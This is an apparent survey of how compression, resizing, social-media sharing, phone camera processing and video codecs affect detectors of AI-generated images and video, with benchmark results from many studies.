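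## Compression, resizing and other post-processing

Many of the marks described so far are strongest in the original file, but few pictures on the internet are original files. An app might save a picture as a JPEG, a website might shrink it and save it again, and someone might then post a screenshot of the result. These ordinary steps affect both real and generated pictures, and they can weaken, move or replace the marks that detectors use. People can also use them deliberately to evade detection.

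### How JPEG discards fine detail

JPEG compresses an image in four steps:

1. Software separates brightness from colour and usually halves the width and height of the two colour channels, because the eye is less sensitive to fine colour detail.
2. It cuts each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 values, subtracts 128 from each value and computes the 64 DCT coefficients of the block.
3. It divides each coefficient by an entry in a quantisation table and rounds the result to a whole number.
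4. It stores these numbers in a compact code that needs very little space for long runs of zeros.

To display the picture, software multiplies each stored number by its table entry and reverses the DCT. If Q(u, v) is the table entry, the coefficient returns as

Ĉ(u, v) = Q(u, v) · round(C(u, v) / Q(u, v))

The quality setting scales the table. Common software uses the standard brightness table unchanged at quality 50 and multiplies its entries by 0.2 at quality 90. Suppose C(7, 0), which measures very fine vertical stripes, has a value of 20. Its entry in the standard table is 61. At quality 50, 20/61 is 0.33, which rounds to 0, so the stripes disappear. At quality 90, the entry is 12, and 20/12 is 1.67, which rounds to 2, so the decoder restores the coefficient as 24.

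Fine artefacts disappear first because they are weak and because the quantisation table has larger entries for fine patterns. The standard entry is 16 for the block's average brightness and 99 for C(7, 7), the finest pattern. A ripple with an amplitude of one brightness level gives C(7, 0) a value of only about 5.7. In an otherwise smooth block, the ripple needs an amplitude of about 5.4 levels to survive quality 50, 1.1 levels at quality 90 and 0.5 levels at quality 95. In a textured block, a weaker ripple can change how a larger coefficient is rounded, so averaging many blocks may still reveal a trace.

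*CO-SPY* (2025) compared the average spectra of 500 real and 500 synthetic images. The spectra differed clearly at high frequencies, but JPEG compression removed much of the difference.

JPEG also adds its own marks because it rounds each block separately. Suppose two neighbouring blocks of sky have average brightnesses of 120.9 and 121.1. At quality 50 they become 120 and 122, so a difference of 0.2 grows to a step of 2 at the border. These steps can occur every eight pixels.

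*On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) derives that a regular grid produces evenly spaced peaks in the spectrum. JPEG peaks lie at multiples of ⅛ cycle per pixel, and a generator that enlarges its grid eightfold can produce peaks at the same positions. Peak positions alone therefore do not distinguish a VAE decoder's output from a JPEG file. When *Beyond Spectral Peaks* (2025) removed the peaks of 8-pixel patterns from generated images, linear detectors became much worse at detecting those images, except for images from FLUX 1.1 Pro and Stable Diffusion 3.5, where only removing 16-pixel patterns had a consistent effect.

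### How resizing moves a pattern

If software scales an image's width and height by a factor s, a pattern with frequency f in the original has the frequency

f′ = f / s

in the result. A pattern that repeats every 8 pixels repeats every 4 after halving, so its frequency rises from 0.125 to 0.25. *Spectral Distribution Aware Image Generation* (2020) gives the same rule for enlargement, where doubling the resolution halves every frequency. No pixel grid can hold frequencies above 0.5, so good resizing software smooths the image first to remove whatever would exceed that limit. The table follows the four spots that an eightfold enlargement can leave.

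| Original frequency | Shrunk to 75% | Shrunk to 50% | Enlarged to 150% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.167 | 0.25 | 0.083 |
| 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.5, mostly filtered out | 0.167 |
| 0.375 | 0.5, mostly filtered out | Filtered out | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | Filtered out | Filtered out | 0.333 |

A linear classifier that has learned large weights at the original four positions will miss most of this evidence. Shrinking the image to 75% may leave two strong spots, but they lie at 0.167 and 0.333, where the classifier has not learned large weights. Halving the image does less harm because one surviving spot lands on 0.25, where the classifier already has a large weight.

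Shrinking a JPEG photograph to 75% also turns its 8-pixel grid into a 6-pixel pattern. Saving the smaller picture as a JPEG then adds a new 8-pixel grid. An analyst who finds a 6-pixel pattern can infer that someone resized the picture, but not whether the pattern came from a generator or an earlier JPEG file.

Cropping does not move frequencies. In *Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies in Deep Network Generated Images*, the radial curves of 1,024-pixel images barely changed after cropping to 768 pixels. At 256 pixels, real and generated curves were harder to tell apart.

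### Losses measured in AIGIBench

Li and colleagues built AIGIBench around four tasks: unfamiliar generators, degraded images, changes to the training images, and the choice between cropping and resizing at test time. They trained 11 detectors on 144,000 images from ProGAN and Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tested them on 25 sets, each with equal numbers of fake and real images.

The degradation task used images that had been compressed at JPEG quality 50, altered with random noise with a standard deviation of four brightness levels, or halved in size and enlarged again. The table shows the percentage of fakes that six of the detectors caught.

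| Detector | Unprocessed | JPEG, quality 50 | Added noise | Halved and enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 71.5 | 33.0 | 58.7 | 66.6 |
| AIDE | 67.0 | 1.5 | 22.4 | 27.4 |
| FreqNet | 66.4 | 1.4 | 48.5 | 63.1 |
| SAFE | 63.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 16.2 |
| NPR | 41.9 | 0.2 | 6.2 | 34.3 |
| CNNDetection | 11.6 | 17.2 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

JPEG compression made most detectors label nearly every image real. Their accuracy on real photographs rose to between 91% and 100%, so overall accuracy understates their failure to detect fakes. The exception was CNNDetection, an older classifier whose standard training includes JPEG-compressed images. It caught slightly more fakes after compression, but few in either case.

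Adding noise probably harms NPR and SAFE because generated images have less noise than photographs, and the added noise makes the differences between their neighbouring pixels more like those in a photograph. UnivFD caught the most fakes after each kind of processing, which is consistent with its use of subject and style, but it wrongly flagged about a quarter of the unprocessed photographs.

Changing the decision threshold would recover only some of these losses. Average precision measures how well a detector ranks fakes above real images, and guessing gives about 50% when the two classes are equally large. After JPEG compression, SAFE's average precision fell from 82.6% to 48.7%, so no threshold would have helped. After images were halved in size and then enlarged, NPR's average precision rose from 73.9% to 81.0%, even though the detector caught fewer fakes. Its scores had all shifted down,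 so a lower threshold would have restored its performance.

Randomly rotating, masking and changing the colours of SAFE's training images raised its accuracy only from 79.5% to 79.9%. In its designers' own tests, each change had improved accuracy, so the benefit apparently depends on the training and test images. Cropping test images instead of resizing them raised SAFE's accuracy on photographs from 63.3% to 96.8% but lowered the share of fakes it caught from 66.5% to 63.0%. UnivFD caught 71.5% of fakes after resizing but only 56.1% after cropping.

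### Milder compression and newer detectors

JPEG quality 50 is heavy compression, and many photographs online are saved at higher quality. But *Fake or JPEG?* (2024) reports that detectors perform much worse on generated images even at quality 95, partly because their training data paired compressed photographs with uncompressed fakes.

*Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) tested detectors at several compression quality levels on the 20 AIGIBench sets that contain fully synthetic images. Between quality 100 and quality 30, balanced accuracy fell from 74.7% to 64.8% for UnivFD, from 85.0% to 70.5% for DDA and from 91.3% to 74.7% for the newer detector GAPL. The paper's own detector, CuRe, dropped only from 92.8% to 90.4%. GAPL handled resizing much better than compression, with 92.7% accuracy on half-size images. CuRe's results suggest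 that compression does not remove all the evidence that an image is synthetic, although they come from its designers.

In the inpainting experiments in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, the detector Corvi2023 still had an AUROC of 95.1% after compression at quality 80, but at a fixed threshold it caught only 61.1% of the fakes. Sightengine, a commercial service, caught 68.0%. After a Gaussian blur, Corvi2023 caught 54.1% and Sightengine caught 40.6%.

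The kind of processing can affect detection more than the amount of detail it removes. *TextRich* (2026) tested the detector NPR on text-heavy pictures from the generator GPT-Image-2. Blur left overall accuracy nearly unchanged, lowering the resolution reduced it, and JPEG compression reduced it the most. A plausible reason is that blur mixes neighbouring pixels the same way everywhere, while JPEG's rounding errors differ from block to block.

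*FAIR* (2026) reports that its training method raised PatchCraft's accuracy by 18.55 points at JPEG quality 95 but lowered it at quality 50. The paper attributes the drop to the marks left by JPEG's 8 × 8 blocks.

Compression occasionally makes detection easier. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) first saved all images at quality 95 so that file format would not reveal which were fake. One reconstruction-based detector's AUROC then fell from 83.5% to 77.5% as compression increased, but on images from BigGAN it rose from 93.4% to 98.4% at quality 50. BigGAN's small, upsampled images seem to react unusually to compression, so an average over generators can hide opposite effects.

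### Pictures shared through social media

Social platforms combine several of these operations, and users repeat them by forwarding pictures. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) reproduces this by sending 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images through services such as WhatsApp, Instagram, X and Telegram, two to six times each. It also includes copies made by photographing a screen or a projection. *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026) explains that such collections are useful because fixed degradation tests cover only some of the conditions that pictures encounter in practice.

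AIGIBench includes fakes collected from X, Facebook and Reddit. The detector SAFE caught 16.4% of them, compared with an average of 63.0% across all 25 test sets. Another detector, UnivFD, caught 55.5% but also flagged 46.7% of the real images in that test. These results don't isolate the effect of the platforms, because the generators are unknown and may be unfamiliar to the detectors.

*REALIS* (2026) separates the two causes by including clean and processed versions of the same pictures. It contains 1.43 million images and covers 42 text-to-image generators. Even after further training on REALIS, the best detector reached an AUROC of only 75.2% for open-source generators on processed images from the hardest subset. Processing also made detectors mistake more real images for fakes, which JPEG compression did not do in AIGIBench.

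*Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) varied the processing of real and generated images independently. The images in each class were left unprocessed, saved as JPEG at quality 75, saved as WebP at quality 80, or re-posted three times, which gives 16 combinations. SaySee, the paper's detector, is calibrated on real images alone. Its AUROC ranged from 93.6% to 99.0%, depending on the combination and the image encoder, and no other method averaged more than 92.1%.

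Without calibration, WebP compression raised the scores of real images by about one standard deviation and hardly changed those of generated images. The calibration measures this shift on real images and subtracts it from the score of every compressed image. This reduced the shift for real images to at most 0.2 standard deviations, but lowered the scores of generated images by 0.8 to 1.0. A correction that prevents false alarms can therefore cause a detector to miss generated images when a format affects the two classes differently.

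### Face restoration, upscaling and beauty filters

Other processing adds detail instead of removing it. Ren, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Deepfake Detectors Work in Reality?*, collected 848 images from eight free face-swapping websites. To find out what the sites did after the swap, they swapped each face with itself, which should have left the pictures unchanged, but every site altered them. Eyelid folds became more pronounced and reflections in the eyes differed, which suggested that the sites used super-resolution, in which a neural network produces a sharper or larger picture.

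Ren and colleagues then applied the restoration networks GFP-GAN and CodeFormer to FaceForensics++. The AUROC of the self-blending detector and of an ordinary EfficientNet classifier fell from above 90% to about 70%. On the website images, AUROC was as low as 53%. They acknowledge that super-resolution does not explain this whole gap, because the website fakes also looked better than the restored FaceForensics++ images.

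Upscaling can also hinder programs that outline the edited part of a picture. *TGIF2* (2026) enlarged spliced images with Real-ESRGAN, a popular upscaling network, and reports that these programs then located the edits much less accurately. Upscaling a real photograph with such a network adds generated texture, so a detector that has learned to associate that texture with fakes may flag the photograph.

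The effect of beauty filters on deepfake detection depends heavily on which images are filtered. Concas and colleagues applied a skin-smoothing filter to real images, to fakes or to both. The table gives the AUROC, in per cent, at the filter's strongest setting.

| Images with smoothed skin | AlexNet, deepfakes | VGG19, deepfakes | AlexNet, face morphs | VGG19, face morphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
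| None | 84.1 | 75.7 | 75.0 | 87.2 |
| Real and fake | 73.7 | 70.2 | 63.8 | 65.0 |
| Real only | 63.9 | 78.7 | 47.7 | 0.9 |
| Fake only | 89.3 | 67.1 | 85.6 | 100.0 |

On face morphs, VGG19 in effect detected smooth skin. It scored almost all the genuine portraits as more suspicious than the morphs when only the portraits had smoothed skin, and it separated the two classes perfectly when only the morphs did. On deepfakes, smoothing had the opposite effect on the same network, so the direction of the error depends on the training data as well as the filter.

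### JPEG AI

In February 2025, the JPEG committee published JPEG AI, the first international image compression standard built on end-to-end trained neural networks. An encoder network turns the image into a grid of latent values, software rounds and stores them, and a decoder network rebuilds the image. The design resembles the autoencoder of a latent diffusion model, but JPEG AI is meant to store existing images rather than create new ones.

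Cannas, Mandelli and colleagues (2024), in *Is JPEG AI going to change image forensics?*, averaged the residuals of thousands of photographs after JPEG AI compression. The spectra had peaks like those of generated images, though weaker. They attribute the peaks to upsampling in the decoder.

The team then tested nine detectors at fixed thresholds. File size is given in bits per pixel, and an uncompressed colour image has 24. At 0.12 bits per pixel, a 12-megapixel photograph takes up about 180 kilobytes. The table gives the percentage of photographs wrongly flagged as fake, then the percentage of fakes missed.

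| Detector | Original files | JPEG AI, 0.12 bits | JPEG AI, 1 bit | Ordinary JPEG, quality 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | 13 / 2 | 99 / 0 | 97 / 0 | 0 / 100 |
| Corvi and colleagues' detector | 0 / 46 | 97 / 2 | 0 / 63 | 11 / 33 |
| UnivFD | 2 / 15 | 42 / 17 | 4 / 21 | 3 / 36 |
| CNNDetection, trained with 10% processed images | 4 / 31 | 56 / 20 | 6 / 36 | 2 / 59 |
| CNNDetection, trained with 50% processed images | 1 / 51 | 16 / 56 | 1 / 53 | 0 / 62 |

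After compression, NPR's result depends almost entirely on the file format. It classifies nearly every JPEG AI image as fake and every ordinary JPEG image as real. The rounding in ordinary JPEG destroys the relationships between neighbouring pixels that NPR measures, whereas the JPEG AI decoder creates similar ones when it upsamples. Visible damage probably doesn't explain the false alarms, because standard measures rated the JPEG AI images as very similar to the originals.

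Most of the other detectors recover when JPEG AI uses more bits. For example, UnivFD's false-alarm rate falls from 42% to 4%. The supplement to *Is JPEG AI going to change image forensics?* also reports tests of NPR on WebP and on HEIC, the iPhone's default photo format. Like ordinary JPEG, both caused more misses but not more false alarms. SaySee's uncorrected scores moved in the opposite direction under WebP, so the effect of a format also depends on the detector.

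Retraining helps only partly. When Cannas and colleagues retrained a detector with JPEG AI versions of 20% of its training images, its false-alarm rate fell from 96% to 65% at 0.12 bits per pixel and from 61% to 25% at 0.5 bits per pixel. Photographs that had been heavily compressed with JPEG AI kept their high scores even after being saved again at higher quality.

A more direct solution is to recognise JPEG AI compression itself. *Three Forensic Cues for JPEG AI Images* (2025) proposes three tests. The first looks for correlations that JPEG AI introduces between the colour channels. The second relies on the fact that repeated compression changes an image less each time. The third looks for traces of rounding in the latent grid, which distinguish a compressed photograph from a generated image.

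### Photographs from phones

Phone cameras also use neural networks, so they raise a similar problem. In the position paper *Deepfakes*, Keuper and Keuper (2025) tested detectors on a few dozen photographs from an iPhone 13 mini and an iPhone 15 Pro. A DCT-based detector correctly classified all the iPhone 13 mini photographs taken in good light, half of those taken in poor light and none from the iPhone 15 Pro. Another detector, CNNSpot, correctly classified all the iPhone 15 Pro photographs. The sample was small, and the photographs had not been shrunk and compressed as benchmark images typically are, so neural processing may not have caused the DCT-based detector's errors.

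Von Stryk and Keuper (2026) ran a much larger test in *LAION-Mobile*, with 12 detectors and 9,115 phone photographs from the web. The false-alarm rates depended heavily on the threshold. UnivFD flagged 0.2% of the photographs with a threshold chosen on older GAN images and 39.1% with one chosen on a recent mixture of generated images. With the recent mixture, the 12 detectors flagged between 17% and 91% of the photographs, and none had an AUROC above 62.4%.

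Heavier neural processing did not generally cause more false alarms. Von Stryk and Keuper compared photographs from phones with heavy neural processing and phones with none. Two detectors wrongly flagged more of the heavily processed photographs, four flagged fewer, and six showed no clear difference. The false-alarm rate of Tiny-LaDeDa, which examines fine texture, was 49 percentage points lower on the heavily processed photographs. Newer phones may remove noise that such detectors mistake for a sign of generation.

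These results provide little evidence about current phones. The heavily processed photographs came from phones released between 2018 and 2020, which mostly combined exposures to reduce noise. Of the 675,816 pictures in the full collection with a known phone release date, only 212 came from phones released in 2021 or later.

Some newer camera functions change what a photograph shows. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* describes a digital zoom that turned the letters R and M on a licence plate into A and N, and a dark scene in which brightening made a QR code unreadable. The paper proposes storing a 180-kilobyte network in the image file so that a viewer can approximately recover the unenhanced picture. The camera has to create this network when it takes the photograph, while it still has the unenhanced version, so the method cannot recover older pictures.

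## Video: motion, frame-by-frame processing and codecs

A video is a sequence of still images, usually 24 to 30 per second. Consecutive frames show almost the same scene, so a detector can compare them and look for changes that a camera would not record. But video is compressed much more heavily than photographs. Full-HD video at 30 frames per second has about 62 million pixels every second, so at a typical streaming rate of 5 megabits per second each pixel gets 0.08 bits, compared with 24 before compression.

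### Flicker and jitter in face swaps

Most face-swapping programs repeat every step, from finding the face to blending it, separately for each frame. *FaceForensics++* (Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool that does this until the source or target video ends. Because the frames are processed separately, small errors that are invisible in a still picture differ between frames, and the face jitters or flickers.

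Suppose the program's estimate of each eye's position has a random error of about one pixel, different in every frame, and the eyes are 160 pixels apart. The two vertical errors then differ by about 1.4 pixels, which tilts the new face by 1.4/160 radians, or half a degree. This tilt shifts the chin, 250 pixels lower, sideways by about 2.2 pixels. A real head moves much more smoothly.

The mask follows the landmarks, so the blended strip moves with them. If a pixel has a brightness of 120 in the new face and 100 in the frame, changing its mask weight from 0.4 to 0.6 raises the blended brightness from 108 to 112, even if the head is still. Colour matching can also add flicker. If a hand crosses the cheek, the average colour of the target face changes, and the correction shifts the colour of the whole new face.

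Tracking one face model through the video avoids some of these errors. The expression-transfer method Face2Face estimates the shape of the person's face in a first pass and then changes only expression, pose and lighting from frame to frame. Its tracking failed when the head turned more than 45 degrees or an object covered the face, so Rössler and colleagues selected suitable videos by hand.

A Fourier transform of one pixel's brightness over time separates jitter from ordinary movement. At 25 frames per second, the fastest measurable change is 12.5 cycles per second. Head movements are mostly slower than a few cycles per second, while errors that are independent in each frame spread evenly over the whole range. *Beyond Spatial Frequency* (2025) applies this transform to each pixel of the face. On the four forgery methods in FaceForensics++, a simple classifier using the result outperformed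 single-image detectors. But the most informative part of the face differed between methods, so a detector that has learned where one method causes flicker may miss flicker from another.

### Upsampling in time

Text-to-video models usually generate a whole clip together, so they have no landmarks to jitter. Most of them use a VAE that compresses the clip in time as well as in space, as Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *VAE Rhythm*. In the standard design, the first frame has its own latent step and each later group of four frames shares one:

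1 + 4n frames → 1 + n latent steps

An 81-frame clip becomes 21 steps, which the decoder expands back into frames. The decoder's filters treat the four frame positions in each group differently, so image quality rises and falls slightly every four frames. A camera records each frame separately and leaves no such pattern.

Sun and colleagues measure the pattern without training a detector:

1. Pass 13 consecutive frames of the clip through an ordinary video VAE and record the reconstruction error of each frame.
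2. Start one frame later and repeat, for 24 starting points in all.
3. From each error, subtract the average error of the same frame over all the windows that contain it. This largely removes the effect of the frame's content.
4. Average the differences within each window and test whether the results repeat at regular intervals.

For a window of W frames starting at frame k, the result is

r(k) = Σⱼ [e(k, j) − ē(k + j)] / ((W − 1) · Ē)

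Here e(k, j) is the error of frame j in the window, ē(k + j) is the average error of that frame over all windows, and Ē is the average of all errors. The sum leaves out the first frame of each window, which the VAE encodes alone. The error is lowest when the window's groups line up with those of the original decoder, which happens at every fourth starting point.

This periodic pattern was significantly stronger in videos from 30 of 36 generator versions than in real videos. The table shows the AUROC for seven of them. The columns give the maximum length of the frame's shorter side when tested.

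| Generator | 480 pixels | 720 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.1 | 99.5% | – |
| Sora | 90.4% | 84% |
| Wan 2.6 | 87.7% | 96.0% |
| Kling 3.0 | 87.2% | 88.2% |
| Seedance 2.0 | 73.5% | 78.5% |
| Veo 3.1 | 57.9% | 73.4% |
| Gen-2 | 30.7% | 26% |

Kling 3.0 has a period of eight frames. Wan 2.6 has a period of about five, which fits a conversion from 24 to 30 frames per second, because four frames at 24 frames per second last as long as five at 30. These scores use the period expected for each generator, which an analyst would not know for an unidentified clip. On DF26, a set of clips from ten generators released in 2025 and 2026, a score that assumes no period reached 76.2%, the best retrained detector reached 70.4%, and human viewers did little better than chance.

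Control experiments suggest that the decoder causes the pattern. When the group passed real clips through a video VAE, the score distinguished them from the originals with an AUROC of 90%. For real clips re-encoded with ordinary video compression, the AUROC was about 49%. The pattern is weak in nearly motionless clips and in clips shrunk well below the size at which the model generated them, so a weak pattern is little evidence that a video is real.

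### How H.264 compresses a video

H.264 is a widely used video codec, a method for compressing and decompressing video. It works in five steps:

1. The encoder stores some frames, called key frames, without reference to any other frame.
2. It divides the frames in between into blocks of 16 × 16 pixels or smaller. For each block, it searches frames it has already encoded for a similar patch and stores the displacement, called a motion vector.
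3. It subtracts that patch from the block. What remains is the coded residual.
4. It transforms the residual in blocks of 4 × 4 or 8 × 8 values with a close relative of the DCT, divides the coefficients by a step size and rounds them. JPEG does much the same with the picture itself.
5. To play the video, the decoder adds the residual to the displaced patch and smooths the block borders.

If the residual rounds to zero, the decoder repeats the old patch. On a still wall, most of the new sensor noise in each frame disappears this way, and the noise of an earlier frame stays on screen. The absence of fresh noise therefore does not show that a video is generated.

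The step size doubles with every six levels of the compression setting. It is roughly 9 at level 23 and 64 at level 40, the two levels used in FaceForensics++, because encoders vary the level somewhat between frames. A coefficient smaller than half a step (about 4.5 at level 23 and 32 at level 40) rounds to zero. A fine pattern with an amplitude of one brightness level produces a coefficient of at most 4 in a 4 × 4 block, so by itself it disappears even at level 23. In an 8 × 8 block the maximum is 8, so some such patterns can survive level 23 but not level 40.

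The same calculation applies to flicker. A uniform change of four brightness levels gives a coefficient of 16 in a 4 × 4 block, which survives compression at level 23 but not at level 40. Noise differences along a seam and weak upsampling patterns are therefore among the first marks to disappear. Strong colour differences and errors in the movement of the head or mouth last longer, because they are large or affect the motion vectors. *Trident* (2025) lists detectors that use these longer-lasting marks, including one designed to resist compression by measuring how facial landmarks rotate over time.

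Codecs also leave periodic marks, since key frames and predicted frames differ in quality. An analyst who finds a regular pattern over time has to rule out the codec and frame-rate conversion before attributing it to a generator.

### Losses at the FaceForensics++ compression levels

Rössler and colleagues compressed their videos at levels 23 and 40 and tested detectors on single frames. The table gives percentage accuracy on an early version of the dataset with three forgery methods. The noise features are counts of patterns in high-pass residuals. The 143 human observers were mostly computer science students.

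| | Uncompressed | Level 23 | Level 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xception, face crop | 99.4 | 97.5 | 85.5 |
| Xception, whole frame | 83.5 | 80.6 | 75.6 |
| Noise features | 97.6 | 70.8 | 56.4 |
| Human observers | 72 | 71 | 61 |

The noise features did nearly as well as Xception on uncompressed video but worse than people at compression level 40, as expected of a method that depends on the finest detail.

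Detection accuracy falls even more when training and test videos are compressed differently. In *Detecting Face2Face Facial Reenactment in Videos* (2020), a network trained on uncompressed video was 99.96% accurate on uncompressed test video, 58.26% after light compression and 52.66% after heavy compression. The same network trained on heavily compressed video was between 91.20% and 96.73% accurate at all three levels.

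Newer experiments confirm that training on real video compression works better than training on JPEG. Aliyev and Rustamov (2026), in *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result*, trained the same network on H.264 frames and on JPEG versions of the frames with the same average pixel error. Training on H.264 raised the AUROC at compression level 40 by 7.48 points. Adding DCT and Fourier inputs to a network already trained on several compression levels gave no detectable benefit. Their data come from older face-swapping tools and from videos compressed only once, so the results may not apply to newer generators or to clips that several platforms have re-encoded.

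### Why image detectors miss generated video

A detector for generated images can examine a video frame by frame, but it usually performs much worse on video than on still images. Vahdati, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Deepfake Images*, tested 11 image detectors on clips from four video generators. The detectors had AUROCs between 89.1% and 99.6% on images and average AUROCs between 50.0% and 69.8% on video.

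To test whether compression was the cause, Vahdati and colleagues retrained eight of the detectors on images compressed with H.264. The average AUROC on video rose by only about five points, and the best detector reached 74.4%. They concluded that video generators leave different traces than image generators do. The spectral peaks typical of image generators were missing from the averaged residuals of some video generators. One of these, Luma, builds a three-dimensional model of the scene and does not use upsampling.

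The compression test probably understates the codec's effect. The retraining images were compressed at levels 0 to 20, and the test videos at level 23. Still images also contain no movement for the codec to predict. When the group trained the detectors on video instead, all of them reached at least 93%, so useful marks survive compression. The cause is still unclear, because training on video teaches a detector about both the new generators and the codec.

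*Video as Natural Augmentation* (Li, Jiang et al., 2026) confirms the drop on newer benchmarks but attributes it to both causes. Motion blur, resizing and compression remove much of the fine detail in real and generated video, which makes the two more alike. Most real videos also store brightness on a scale from 16 to 235. Stretching these 220 levels over the usual 256 leaves 36 empty, a pattern that may be absent from the photographs a detector was trained on. Video generators also add their own traces.

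The table shows average percentage accuracy on four image benchmarks and four video benchmarks. B-Free, like DDA, trains on photographs and reconstructed versions of them.

| Detector | Training data | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | Images | 80.3 | 51.7 |
| Effort | Images | 82.3 | 69.5 |
| DDA | Images | 87.1 | 68.9 |
| B-Free | Images | 91.2 | 70.6 |
| DeMamba | Video | 57.7 | 69.2 |
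| VINA | Images and video | 94.1 | 90.4 |

VINA, the group's own detector, examines single frames. It is also trained to produce similar internal features for generated images and generated video. With other training sets, its accuracy on video was 79.5% and 82.9%, so accuracy depends heavily on the choice of videos. The group compared the possible causes by plotting image statistics but did not test each one separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

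Detectors trained on video also perform worse on unfamiliar generators. In *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection*, Ma, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained ten video classifiers on clips from one generator, Open-Sora. Nine of them had an AUROC above 98% on Open-Sora, but the ten classifiers' average scores across 20 open-source generators ranged from 66% to 84%. One classifier scored 100% on Open-Sora and 48.7% on Wan 2.1. All the videos were in H.264 format, so differences in file format are unlikely to explain the drop.

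Vahdati and colleagues found a similar drop, from 99.0% on familiar generators to 72.7% on unfamiliar ones. Their best detector improved from 53.0% to 98.2% on OpenAI's Sora after further training on less than a minute of Sora video. The test used only 38 Sora clips, so it covers a small range of scenes. Further training also requires the analyst to have examples from the new generator.

### Consistency between frames

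Some detectors process several frames together, often with filters that cover time as well as width and height. *Deepfake Detection in Social Media* (2026) adds a training penalty based on how consistent a network's features are from frame to frame. Its detector was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than a single-frame Xception on high-quality deepfakes. Blinking and changes between brief facial expressions were the most useful cues.

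Consistency between frames is a weaker cue in recent generated video. When Sun and colleagues retrained DeCoF, which measures this consistency, its AUROC was 80.6% on older open-source generators but 59.8% on DF26. ReStraV, which measures how smoothly a video's frames change in the feature space of a pretrained network, reached 57.4% on DF26. This is likely because developers tune new models to viewers' preferences, which removes visible flicker and deformation.

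Viewers do not notice the four-frame pattern, so developers have less reason to remove it. Adding the pattern's score to 19 existing detectors improved each of them on DF26 by 6.7 to 23.7 points. The gain was small or negative for generators with a weak pattern.

*TRACE* (2026) instead passes the clip through a pretrained video generator. The generator estimates how each frame would change on the path from noise to a finished video, and the detector compares these estimates between adjacent frames. *TRACE* did substantially better than earlier methods on videos from unfamiliar generators in the benchmark by Ma and colleagues.

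### Motion residuals

A motion residual is the part of a frame that movement cannot explain. If v is the displacement of the scene at position x since the previous frame, then

r(x, t) = I(x, t) − I(x − v, t − 1)

If a camera adds independent noise of variance σ² to each frame, r has a variance of 2σ² even when the estimate of v is perfect. A generated video may have too little noise, or texture that does not move with the object. *Latent Advection Deficit* (2026) applies this idea to changes between latent grids instead of pixels, partly because re-encoding alters fine pixel detail.

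Compression limits this approach because H.264 itself subtracts a motion-compensated prediction and discards small remainders. *Dynamic texture analysis for detecting fake faces in video sequences* (2020) reports that the average accuracy of a related method, which measures how fine texture changes over time, fell on FaceForensics++ from about 90% with lighter compression to about 70% at level 40.

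### Pulse signals in the face

Blood absorbs more light than the surrounding tissue, so skin changes colour very slightly with each heartbeat. To measure this, software tracks the face, averages its colour in each frame and keeps only the changes between 0.7 and 3 cycles per second, or 42 to 180 beats per minute. Averaging makes this weak signal measurable by reducing noise. If each pixel has independent noise of two brightness levels, the average of 100,000 skin pixels has noise of about 0.006 levels.

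Early pulse detectors relied on the assumption that a face swap destroys the pulse signal. *pyVHR*, a software package for measuring pulse from video, includes a deepfake test on FaceForensics++ based on this assumption. The assumption often fails for newer face swaps. In 2025, researchers filmed 12 people in a studio, measured the heart rates of some of them with sensors and made 858 face-swapped videos from the recordings. They could extract a plausible heart rate from every fake.

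The pulse in the fakes came from the driving video, which supplies the movements and expressions. The heart rate measured in genuine videos differed from the sensor reading by 1.80 beats per minute on average. The heart rate in fakes differed from the driving person's by 1.85 beats per minute for pair-specific autoencoders and 3.24 for the live-swapping program DeepFaceLive. Colour matching may be one way the pulse transfers, because it would also copy the slight colour change with each heartbeat. An autoencoder can also pass on the skin colour of the target face.

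Some earlier pulse-based detectors may have relied little on heartbeats. FakeCatcher, from 2020, separated real from fake videos better with signals between 4.68 and 15 cycles per second than with signals at human heart rates. The higher-frequency signals are too fast to be a heartbeat, but jitter and compression noise can produce them.

The spatial pattern of the pulse may still be useful, because blood reaches different parts of the face at slightly different times and a fake may not reproduce those delays. A classifier trained on maps of local blood flow reached an AUROC of 87.4% in a preliminary test on some of the studio videos. The pulse signal was weaker in face swaps than in genuine recordings, but heavy compression also weakens a real pulse. In the compressed FaceForensics++ videos, many extracted heart rates were implausible, so a missing pulse in a low-quality clip is poor evidence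 of a fake.

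## How training data misleads detectors, and aligned training

A detector learns from images labelled real or fake, and training rewards any clue that separates the two groups, including clues that have nothing to do with image generation. If every photograph in the training set has been JPEG-compressed and none of the fakes has, the detector can tell them apart almost entirely by compression. It does well on test images from the same source but misses a generated image saved as a JPEG. This is an example of transformation bias, in which a detector treats a harmless processing step as a sign that an image is real or fake. Some early papers mentioned the problem, and since about 2024 researchers have measured it more systematically and built training sets to avoid it.

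### One GAN, many generators

In *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now* (2019), Sheng-Yu Wang and colleagues asked whether images from different generators share detectable marks. They trained an ordinary image classifier on photographs and images from a single GAN, ProGAN, then tested it on other generators. It detected many of their images, and later studies use it as a baseline, called CNNDetection or CNNSpot.

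The group also altered the training images at random. In one version, each image had a 50% chance of being blurred and a 50% chance of being saved as a JPEG, at a quality between 30 and 100. These random changes, known as data augmentation, discourage a classifier from relying on marks that blur or compression would remove. They generally improved the results on images from other generators.

A replication published in 2021 under the same title found a more mixed effect. A classifier trained on ProGAN images of eight kinds of subject had an average precision over 11 generators of 92.1% without augmentation and 90.0% with it. Augmentation raised average precision on GauGAN from 75.2% to 95.0% but lowered it on a set of deepfakes from 97.4% to 77.9%. Some generators probably leave their clearest marks in the fine detail that augmentation trains a classifier to ignore.

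### JPEG photographs and PNG fakes

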